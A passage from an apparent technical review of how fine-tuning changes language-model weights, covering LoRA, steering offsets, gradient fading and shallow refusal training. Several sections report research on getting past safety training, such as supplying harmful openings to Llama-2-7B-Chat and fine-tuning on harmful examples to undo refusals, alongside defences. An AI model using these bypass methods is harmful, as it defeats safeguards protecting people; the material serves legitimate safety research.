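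It is less clear how much the model learned. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. For a second experiment, the same paper lists the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, a figure taken from an earlier study. If different prompts or scoring explain the gap between 76% and 88.2%, up to 12 of the 15 points gained with 13 numbers could reflect better-formatted answers.

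The result also depends on the model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and reached 85% with about 500. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come close to full fine-tuning.

LoRA doesn't always match full fine-tuning. *GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two after RL on mathematics, medicine and coding. The table shows its results beside those of the second TinyLoRA experiment, which used harder training problems and a very small KL penalty (0.001).

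| Source | Model and test | Update | Before | Limited update | Full fine-tuning | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, six maths tests | 13 numbers | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Morris and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, six maths tests | 196 numbers | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | LoRA, rank 16 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 63% |
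| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three medical tests | LoRA | 63.1 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, three coding tests | LoRA | 77.6 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 67% |

AIME is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems a year, so LoRA's shortfall there is about one problem. The learning rate may also explain some of it. Thinking Machines also trained Qwen3-8B on the same mathematics dataset and found that LoRA progressed almost identically to full fine-tuning, but only after choosing the best learning rate for each. LoRA's was about ten times higher. Even the least favourable row shows that a small update can produce most of the improvement.

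These results all come from RL with rewards for correct answers, mostly in mathematics. Thinking Machines didn't test DPO, and the limit of one bit per answer doesn't automatically apply to it. The limit holds because the model writes the answers itself, so their text contains no new information about which answers earn a reward. The text in a preference dataset can contain a lot of such information, as in the GPT-2 experiment, where the rejected continuations showed what toxic text looks like.

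Other evidence suggests that reducing toxicity needs little capacity. Yang and colleagues used a single probe vector of 1,024 numbers to choose the 1% changes to GPT-2's neurons that matched DPO's effect.

### Training only an offset

Training a vector to add to the residual stream always produces an offset, because the pretrained weights stay frozen. If such a vector works as well as ordinary preference training, an offset is enough to achieve that performance. This wouldn't show that ordinary training produces offsets, since it can also change the pretrained features.

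Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tested a flexible version of this idea on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes the residual stream at one layer as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. They trained a small adapter that reads the stream and sets, for each feature, whether to amplify it, suppress it or leave it alone. The matching directions are then added to the stream:

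$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{steered}}=\mathbf{x}+\mathrm{Decoder}(\mathbf{v}),$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ lists the adjustments. A later matrix $W$ that reads the stream computes $W\mathbf{x}+W\,\mathrm{Decoder}(\mathbf{v})$, the same result that a suitable low-rank change to $W$ would give on that input.

The training loss was SimPO's, which has no reference model or KL penalty. The baseline was ordinary SimPO training of every weight.

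| Model | Training | Preference loss | GSM8K (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | None | 6.99 | 53.45 | 8.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | All weights | 2.19 | 4.40 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Offset only | 2.58 | 7.05 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | None | 6.09 | 75.73 | 34.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | All weights | 2.74 | 77.78 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Offset only | 2.46 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

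On the preference loss, the offset did nearly as well as full training in the smaller model and better in the larger one. The runs for the larger model were not matched, because its fully trained version was a public release. But the steered models wrote badly. On AlpacaEval, where another model compares answers to open-ended prompts, the 9B model's win rate fell from about 35% to almost nothing, and its score on GSM8K fell to zero.

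An offset at one layer was thus enough to satisfy the preference loss, but not to produce a good model. The 9B result also shows that preserving pretrained features does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. The pretrained weights were all intact, so removing the adapter would have restored the original model, but the steered model could no longer do grade-school mathematics. The equivalent in the "pig" example would be an offset that also acts on the farm prompts.

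Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed features for style to extreme values because it was trained without a KL penalty, but they didn't run a version with one. If they are right, a penalty would have protected the model's answers. Its features were protected either way because the model's weights were frozen.

Their evidence about style comes from switching off parts of the trained adapter. When they switched off its adjustments to features for formatting and punctuation, the 2B model's loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off its adjustments to features for honesty, safety and ethics raised the loss only to 2.63. The 9B model's loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 in the first case and to 2.67 in the second. A language model had sorted the features into these groups, and its labels agreed only moderately with human ones. When they trained new adapters that couldn't adjust the style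 features, the 9B model recovered a little, to 18.57% on GSM8K and a win rate of 5.57%.

Ferrao and colleagues also tried fixed steering vectors, which add the same offset to every input, but these reduced the preference loss less than the adapter did. An offset that imitates preference training apparently has to depend on context, as a LoRA update can.

### How an update can have both low and full rank

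The word "rank" covers different measurements, so a rank-1 update could be enough even though ordinary fine-tuning produces updates of nearly full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues measured ranks above 99% of the maximum in both DPO and RL.

Their figures are for numerical rank, which counts even the slightest changes, so rounding alone can make it very high. Adding a rank-1 update to a matrix and then rounding each weight to bfloat16 scatters rounding errors across the matrix, so the difference from the original will usually have full or nearly full rank.

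Effective rank measures how many directions hold most of the change. One version is the stable rank,

$$\mathrm{srank}(\Delta W)=\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the change $\Delta W$ and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. Suppose the change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has one singular value of 1 and 4,095 singular values of 0.01. Its numerical rank is 4,096, but its stable rank is about 1.4.

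*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* tracks the stable rank of updates during training. On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own answers, using a stronger teacher model's probabilities to guide it at every token. The stable rank of the student's updates stayed low and varied little. In supervised fine-tuning it grew over the run, and in RL it shrank to about the level seen in distillation. The distilled model's weights had moved considerably further than the RL model's, so small updates alone don't explain the low rank.

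Neither kind of rank measures how a direction affects the model's behaviour, because a large change may affect only inputs that never occur, while a small one may alter many predictions. To find out, researchers have to restrict the update to certain directions and test the model. The distillation experiments did this by confining later training to 16 directions that emerged early in the run. Distillation worked as well as before, but supervised fine-tuning got worse.

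That result is more direct evidence about ordinary training than LoRA's success, because these 16 directions came from the run itself. LoRA's success shows only that a good low-rank update exists. However, the run used distillation rather than preference training, so the natural next experiment would be to confine a DPO run in the same way.

### Where the changes go: three gates

A small update could still delete a feature, so the location of the changes matters too. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that other groups had trained by RL from the same 1.5-billion-weight starting model, using different data and algorithms. For any two models, of the weights in one layer's matrices that changed in at least one of them, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They proposed a sequence of three "gates" to explain why the pretrained model seems to determine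 where changes appear.

The KL anchor limits the size of each step. Each RL step fits the model to a target: its current output distribution, reweighted towards rewarded answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that for small steps, the updated model's KL divergence from the current model is at most about as large as the target's.

Some algorithms have no KL penalty but clip their updates, which is meant to keep the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If every ratio stays in that range, the KL divergence over an answer of $T$ tokens is at most

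$$-T\log(1-\varepsilon).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 1,000 tokens, the bound allows 223 nats in a single step, which is hardly a restriction. It becomes much tighter and proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ only if the steps are already small.

This anchor compares each model with the one a step earlier, whereas the KL penalty in the first claim compares the model with a fixed reference. Many small steps can therefore add up to a large change, and in one run without a penalty, the divergence from the starting model rose steadily. Zhu and colleagues left out the penalty in most of their own runs so that it wouldn't obscure how the weights move.

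Model geometry is supposed to determine where a limited step goes. The rank-1 pieces of a pretrained matrix with the largest singular values define its *principal* directions. A small change can't turn these directions far, because the sine of the angle they turn through is at most the size of the change divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values. With a change of size 0.1 and a gap of 2, the angle is at most about 3 degrees.

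That bound holds for any small change, so it explains why principal directions survive but not why training would avoid them. Zhu and colleagues argue that training avoids them because a step with a limited KL divergence goes mostly into directions that have little effect on the outputs. Measuring those effects directly would take too much computation for models that write long answers, so they look instead at *principal weights*, the entries that are largest when only the biggest rank-1 pieces are kept. RL changed fewer of these than chance would predict.

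The last gate is precision, the bfloat16 rounding that hides very small changes. The larger a weight is, the larger a change must be to show up. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity went away.

Rounding also complicates the evidence for the geometry gate. If updates were about the same size everywhere, rounding would hide them more often in large weights than in small ones. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding alone could make RL appear to change them less often. Comparing the weights in a more precise format would help distinguish the two explanations.

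#### The test with disrupted geometry

To test whether the model's geometry influences which weights RL changes, Zhu and colleagues rearranged the attention weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base. They rotated matched pairs of matrices so that the rotations cancelled out, and in one of the layers they also shuffled the attention heads. These changes left the model's function exactly the same. They then trained the model by RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from a run on the unmodified model. The overlap fell to chance in the two rearranged layers but stayed high in the others.

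The experiment shows that the positions depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged, but it is weaker evidence that RL favors directions with little effect on the outputs. The rotations don't change a matrix's singular values, and under plain gradient descent the rotated model would learn the same change in function as the original, spread over different entries. The overlap would then fall to chance even if RL didn't favor such directions.

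Another experiment restricted which weights could change. A 1.5-billion-weight model averaged 53.8% on four maths tests when only its principal weights were trained, 55.4% when only the remaining half were trained, and 57.4% when all of them were trained. Training only the principal weights was therefore less effective, but the model still learned.

Adapters aimed at principal directions give mixed results. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts its adapters from those directions. Zhu and colleagues found that it brought no clear gain over LoRA and that training often collapsed at high learning rates. In *GeoRA*, PiSSA beat LoRA in seven of eight maths comparisons, but its scores for instruction following and truthfulness fell more. Llama's instruction-following score, for example, fell from 80.0% to 74.8% with PiSSA and to 77.9% with LoRA. TinyLoRA also trained models successfully with updates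 that lie entirely in each matrix's top two directions, so RL can work by changing only principal directions, even if it usually changes others.

Intact principal directions are only modest evidence that training erased no features. These directions describe patterns shared by many neurons, so replacing one of the 4,096 value vectors in a GPT-2 layer with an unrelated vector of the same length would barely change them.

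#### Distillation and preference training

*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* extends the account to a training method that gives the model more information per answer. Its main comparison uses versions of Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics:

| Measurement | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged in bfloat16 | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation of principal directions in one layer | over 10° | about 1° | under 0.5° |
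| Relative change in singular values | about 0.001 | about 0.0001 | about 0.00001 |
| Share of changed weights among the smallest 30% | 32% | 54% | 73% |

Distillation falls between the other two methods on every measure. The paper argues that the same gates apply, but guidance at every token allows updates in more directions and makes them larger, so more changes survive rounding. The comparison is flawed because the supervised update starts from the pretrained model, while the other two start from the supervised model.

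Controls in the same paper suggest that something other than on-policy answers keeps the rank low. The stable rank followed much the same course when other models wrote the answers, but mixing in the RL objective altered that course. On-policy data may therefore protect a model's old abilities, as the experiments on forgetting suggest, without causing its updates to occupy few directions.

The direct evidence about preference training comes from two public models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO and after SimPO. Zhu and colleagues found that in both models the singular values stayed nearly the same, the principal directions turned only slightly, and the changes again tended to miss principal weights. They did not repeat the rotation test for DPO or SimPO.

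The KL anchor, as Zhu and colleagues derive it, can't explain these two cases because DPO and SimPO learn from a fixed set of answers and don't clip their updates. According to Ferrao and colleagues, SimPO relies on a low learning rate to keep the model from drifting. A low learning rate is also the simplest explanation for the tiny weight changes in GPT-2.

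## Refusal training and the gradient that fades once the answer has changed

According to the third claim, the gradient shrinks once the model's answers have changed, so training may do little to the features behind the old answers. The gradient can fade over the course of training, along the tokens of an answer, or across the features that could produce the new behaviour. Much of the research concerns refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests.

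### Fading over the course of training

For a single preference pair with margin $m$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracket is the direction that raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales the bracket and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. The table shows this factor for $\beta=0.1$. The last column assumes plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate and a bracket whose effect on the margin stays constant.

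| Margin | Factor | Share of starting value | Steps to get there, relative to a margin of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 24% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 1.3% | 18 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.009% | 2,600 |

The gradient never quite reaches zero, but progress soon becomes very slow. A smaller $\beta$ delays this. With $\beta=0.01$, the factor at a margin of 50 is still 76% of its starting value, so the outputs have to move much further before training slows. The factor also seems to protect the model, since Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO without it could make the model degenerate.

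RMSprop, the optimizer Lee and colleagues used on GPT-2, divides each weight's gradient by its recent size. If the factor fell to 1% for every pair at once, RMSprop would enlarge the steps again and undo most of the fading. With RMSprop, the factor therefore mainly shifts influence from pairs with large margins to pairs the model still gets wrong.

Fading also doesn't favour offsets over erasure by itself. The factor is one number per pair, so it shrinks the gradient by the same proportion for the weights that hold a feature and the weights that build an offset. In the "pig" example with a single offset parameter, the gain had already lost 94% of its value when the logit reached its target, so a gradient that faded at that point would have preserved only the remaining 6%. Fading limits the total change, but how much of it falls on the feature depends on the sums of squared effects.

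#### When rewards barely vary

In RL, the gradient can fade without any margin. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x;\theta)$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|\le 6L\,\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the answer, $\gamma$ measures how much the model's logits change when its weights change, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. If every answer earns the same reward, STD is zero and the reward contributes no gradient.

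Suppose a polite reply gets a reward of 1, an insult gets 0, and the model insults with probability $p$. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of an insult then has size $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the model insults half the time, 0.0099 when it insults once in a hundred answers, and 0.0001 when it insults once in ten thousand. The gradient shrinks because the model rarely produces an insult for training to penalize.

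The formula is symmetric, so the gradient is just as small for a model that insults 99.99% of the time. Razin and colleagues focused mainly on this kind of case, where the reward is low and training can't raise it. They examined seven text-generation datasets with the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a nearly constant reward far below the best possible, and RL barely improved it. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before RL helped. On some datasets, supervised fine-tuning on only 1% of the prompts let RL reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised fine-tuning on all of them.

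Razin and colleagues also found that Adam, the usual optimizer in RL, doesn't solve the problem. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt whose gradient has vanished still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. A feature can therefore survive RL because the model's training answers never displayed it, so there was no gradient to begin with.

A KL penalty changes the point at which the gradient fades. With the penalty, each answer's effective reward is $r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every answer at the closed-form optimum. Because all answers then have the same effective reward, the gradient is zero even though the insult still has some probability.

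### Refusals that change the first few tokens

The gradient also varies within an answer, most clearly in refusals, which tend to open the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which its developers had trained to refuse them. It began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much depends on the opening, they supplied the first words of the answer to base models, which have only been through pretraining. The table shows how often these models then produced harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4.

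| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models could already continue a refusal once it had begun, so refusal training can get most of its effect by making the opening more likely.

Developers' refusal training seems to mainly change how a model predicts the first few tokens of its answer. Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and compared how the trained and base versions of Llama and Gemma predicted each next token. The KL divergence between the two versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the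 first 40.

A model can make a harmful answer improbable by changing a single prediction, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the first token's probability drops to zero, so does the whole answer's, even if the model would still complete the answer with certainty after that token. Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training does little to change the later predictions. Human-written example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer, so they don't train the model to refuse partway through one. In RL, the model is scored on its own answers, and once these start with a refusal, it almost never reaches the later part of a harmful answer.

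### When the harm is already settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a formula for the gradient at each position. Let $H(y)$, between 0 and 1, be the harm done by a complete answer. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm after the first $t$ tokens, with the model writing the rest. The *score* $s_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $t$ more likely. A standard identity for RL gives

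$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[H]=\mathbb{E}\Big[H(y)\sum_t s_t\Big].$$

The score at position $t$ depends only on tokens up to $t$, so averaging over everything after that token replaces $H(y)$ with $h_t$. The score also averages to zero over the possible next tokens, because their probabilities always sum to 1. The average of $h_t s_t$ is therefore a covariance:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[H]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(h_t,s_t\mid y_{<t})\big].$$

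If the expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, the covariance is zero. Young calls the last position that can affect the harm the *harm horizon*. Positions beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm.

In a two-token example, the first token either complies or refuses. If it complies, the second gives harmful details 90% of the time and breaks off 10% of the time. The table shows the gradient of expected harm with respect to the log-odds of complying and of giving details.

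| What counts as harm | Chance of complying | Gradient, first token | Gradient, second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying at all | 40% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Giving the details | 40% | 0.216 | 0.036 |
| Giving the details | 1% | 0.0089 | 0.0009 |

In the top row, the first token determines the harm, so the second gets no gradient. In the middle row, the second token still affects the harm. Young shows that the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of its *harm information*, the part of the variance in harm that the token at that position explains. In the middle row, the first token explains 84% of the variance and the second explains 16%.

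The bottom row shows the gradient after training has made compliance rare. Whether the response is harmful still isn't settled after the first token, but the gradient at the second token is a fortieth of what it was, because the model so rarely reaches that point. This explanation comes from Qi and colleagues and is separate from Young's theorem. It also fits the third claim better, since the signal fades because the answer has changed, whereas in the top row it was absent from the start.

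The gradient beyond the harm horizon is zero only on average. Methods such as GRPO give a whole answer one score, so a bad score lowers the probability of every token in that answer, including those that made no difference. The updates to those tokens cancel over many samples, but a real run has a limited number, so the remaining noise still moves the weights.

### The base model's confidence

The covariance formula averages over answers sampled from the current model, so it doesn't directly apply to DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of answers. The DPO loss includes every token of both answers and scales each token's gradient by the same factor. If DPO also changes mainly the opening of an answer, something else must weaken the signal from later tokens.

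Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that the cause is the base model's confidence. Once an answer has begun, the base model already expects the rest, which leaves training little to correct. They assume that beyond some position the base model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above $1-\epsilon$. At the start of training, the gradient of such a token's log-probability then has size at most

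$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights. With $\epsilon=0.01$ the bound is about $0.14\,C$. The argument covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and applies to refusals and harmful answers alike.

Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and levelled off around 0.5. They treat this as satisfying a softer version of their assumption, because 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible.

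The average probability of later tokens, 0.5, is too low for the bound to be useful. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound is $2C$, but no token's gradient can exceed $\sqrt2\,C$. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, which is nearly 1 for an unexpected opening token and 0.5, on average, for a later one. Each later token therefore gets about half the gradient, but there are far more later tokens. A refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long. Confidence can explain why each later token matters less, but it can't explain why later predictions hardly change unless the gradients from later tokens largely cancel out.

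Lyu and colleagues extend the result to many training steps with a theorem that limits the learning rate. Much of the result depends on this limit. If $\epsilon=0.01$ and later predictions may shift by at most 0.05, the limit also keeps early predictions from shifting by more than about 0.2, assuming that early logits are no more sensitive to the weights than later ones. Real refusal training shifts early predictions far more than that.

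Direct measurements further support the idea. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, undoing its refusal training, the first few tokens of those answers had much higher losses and larger gradients than the rest because the model had assigned them lower probability.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues give a different explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so the network's computations at early positions affect more terms of the loss than those at late positions. They also argue that the longer context dilutes the gradient at later positions. Both effects concern where in the text the gradient arises, but a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a stronger gradient at the start can still change what the model does at the end.

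### When one feature is enough

The third kind of fading occurs among the features that training could change. In *gradient starvation*, a network tends to stop learning from other useful features once one of them is enough to keep the loss low. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to sort points in a plane into two classes. When a straight cut along the horizontal axis couldn't quite separate the classes, the network also used the vertical axis and learned a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly made the straight cut possible, and the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard forms of regularization made no difference.

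The explanation is that examples the network already classifies correctly lose their influence on the gradient. The accompanying theorem covers a network that is linear in its weights, with two classes and two interacting features of unequal strength. In this setting, strengthening the stronger feature makes the trained network use the weaker one less. The idea carries over to DPO, which applies the same logistic loss to $\beta$ times the margin.

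The "pig" example with one offset parameter works the same way. The gain produced most of the change in the logit, so the offset supplied only 6% of it. If the offset had been trained alone, it would have had to supply the whole change.

If an offset is the stronger route, it can satisfy the loss before training changes the pretrained feature much. This is the most direct argument for the third claim. But gradient starvation limits changes to whichever route is weaker, and in that example the weaker route was the offset, so training nearly erased the feature. The third claim therefore depends on the second, because the offset has to be the easier change.

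The starvation theory is also about features a network fails to learn, whereas the question here is whether a network fails to unlearn one. It defines a feature as a direction in the network's response to its training data, which may not match any single value vector. GPT-2's toxic vectors barely changed during preference training, which is consistent with the theory, but the small learning rate could also explain this.

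To counter starvation, the same paper replaces the usual penalty on large weights with one on the square of the network's outputs, which keeps the strong feature from dominating. One could add a similar penalty on the margin in DPO, train one model with it and one without it to the same toxicity, and compare their toxic vectors. If starvation protects these vectors, they should change more in the model trained with the penalty.

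### What a missing signal leaves in the weights

Young then estimates how far the trained model moves from the base model at each position. The objective is $\lambda$ times the expected harm plus the KL divergence from the base model. At the optimum, the divergence at position $t$ is at most of order $\lambda^2$ times that position's harm information, so the trained model keeps the base model's predictions at positions where the harm is already determined.

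This result assumes that $\lambda$ is small and that each position has its own parameters. In our notation $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives a $\lambda$ of 10, and Young's approximation may not hold. The closed-form solution leads to the same conclusion without either assumption, provided the model can represent any distribution. If only the first $k$ tokens affect the harm, every continuation of the same first $k$ tokens gets the same factor $e^{-\lambda H}$. This factor cancels, so the predictions after token $k$ match the base model's exactly.

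A real transformer shares its weights across positions, so an update that changes the opening can also alter later predictions that received no training signal of their own. Young concludes in an appendix that later positions do change, but in ways unrelated to harm. This follows directly from the definition, because nothing after the harm horizon can be related to harm, but it also leads to a testable prediction. At late positions in a harmful answer, the trained model should differ from the base model without being any more likely to break off and refuse.

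A KL penalty could reduce these side effects by pulling the later predictions back towards the base model's. But the usual penalty is computed only on answers the model produces. Once the model refuses nearly every harmful request, it almost never samples a harmful continuation, so neither the reward nor the penalty has much effect on its predictions there.

In measurements relevant to the prediction, Bach and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the trained and base models of Llama 3.1 8B was about 1.8 at early positions and still about 0.5 at late ones. In a related comparison between a Llama 3.1 base model and a trained Llama 3 model, the tokens that the base model favoured most over the trained one were mainly punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, which fits a change unrelated to harm. Part of that difference may come from the change of version.

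In another experiment, however, Bach and colleagues exaggerated the difference between the base model and the trained one. At each step of writing an answer, they lowered the scores of the tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained model did. After an opening of four harmful tokens, this reduced the share of harmful answers from 47.5% to 0.2%. If the remaining differences had nothing to do with harm, exaggerating them shouldn't have brought refusals back. Whether the answer would be harmful evidently wasn't settled by the fourth token, though that is still early.

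#### Depth along the answer and survival in the network

"Shallow" describes where in an answer the predictions changed, not how much of the network training left intact, although the two are related. If a trained model predicts the later part of a harmful answer as the base model does, it must still have the knowledge and skills needed for those predictions. The harmful answers that Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote after being given a few tokens are even better evidence that training hadn't erased what it needed to write them, because the experimenters didn't change its weights.

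We can learn less from this evidence about whatever made the base model comply. The opening predictions did change, but we can't tell from a KL divergence whether an offset or erasure changed them. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers to new requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. Such a quick return suggests that the old tendency was still there, though they had no control model that had never complied.

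Pretrained features can also survive training that changes more than the first few tokens of an answer. Ferrao and colleagues trained steering adapters that could alter every token while all the pretrained weights stayed frozen.

Qi and colleagues also used a fading gradient on purpose, to protect refusals against later fine-tuning. Their loss multiplies the gradient at token $t$ by

$$w_t=2\sigma(-\beta_t d_t),$$

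where $d_t$ is how much fine-tuning has raised that token's log-probability. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When $d_t$ reaches 1, the second token's gradient has fallen to 24% of its normal strength, while a later token's is still at 95%.

| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Before | Ordinary loss | Fading loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
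| 100 harmful examples | Harmful answers, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | Summary score, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |

With the fading loss, both models kept refusing after the harmful fine-tuning, and Llama still learned to summarize almost as well. Making the gradient fade sooner can therefore preserve an existing behaviour. The test measured behaviour, so we can't tell from it which weights the fading protected.

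### Training that supplies a signal later in the answer

If later predictions stay the same because training gives no reason to change them, an objective that gives a reason should change them. Qi and colleagues tested this with 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they gave the model the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal. To preserve its other behaviour, they also trained it on its own earlier answers to harmless requests.

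| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after 5 supplied tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful answers after 40 supplied tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 51.8% | 49.5% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the refusals, though often less successfully than on the original model. A change that reaches far into the answer can evidently leave the old behaviour recoverable.

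Young derives an objective with a similar effect. It adds a penalty whenever the model, partway through a harmful answer, fails to give a token that starts a refusal. Beyond the harm horizon, the optimal model raises the log-odds of such a token by $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$, where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how quickly it weakens at later positions. If the base model would start a refusal 1% of the time, $\mu=5$ and $\gamma=1$ raise that to 60% at every position. With $\gamma=0.98$, it is only 6% at the fiftieth token. Like the closed-form solution for preference training, this specifies the outputs but not how the network produces them.

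Choosing which tokens to train on can also provide a training signal later in the answer. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own answers, but only at tokens selected as relevant to safety. The length of the answers used for the selection determined whether the selected tokens went beyond the superficial opening. The selection failed when an unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers. Its refusals depended so much on the opening that the method picked mostly line breaks, and the model became much less safe.

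Some recent methods have the model reason about safety before it answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation and then output a token that gives its decision. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training extended over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. Young's account would predict this, since the change is concentrated where the outcome is determined, and that point comes later here.

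*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that rewarding safe reasoning produced a more lasting change. Divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and answer on safety prompts, but was very low on general prompts. The fading along the answer therefore depends on the training objective and data, and need not occur in preference training. The low divergence on general prompts fits an offset that acts only on safety prompts, but erasing a feature that general prompts never use would give the same result.

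## Base and aligned models compared token by token, and the superficial alignment hypothesis

A base model can usually finish a refusal that someone else has begun, so it has little to learn from refusal training beyond how to begin one. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar idea about alignment in general, including supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Under their *superficial alignment hypothesis*, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

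The hypothesis and the argument for offsets both describe later training as a light addition to a nearly finished network. But the hypothesis is about where useful abilities come from, rather than what happens to unwanted features, which is the subject of the argument for offsets.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment mainly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned the pretrained 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. Three quarters of these examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The training used the ordinary supervised loss, with no preference data or reinforcement learning.

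Human raters then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as the other model's on 43% of the prompts for GPT-4, 58% for Bard and 65% for DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. All the other models date from April 2023 or earlier, so the experiment now matters mainly as the origin of the hypothesis.

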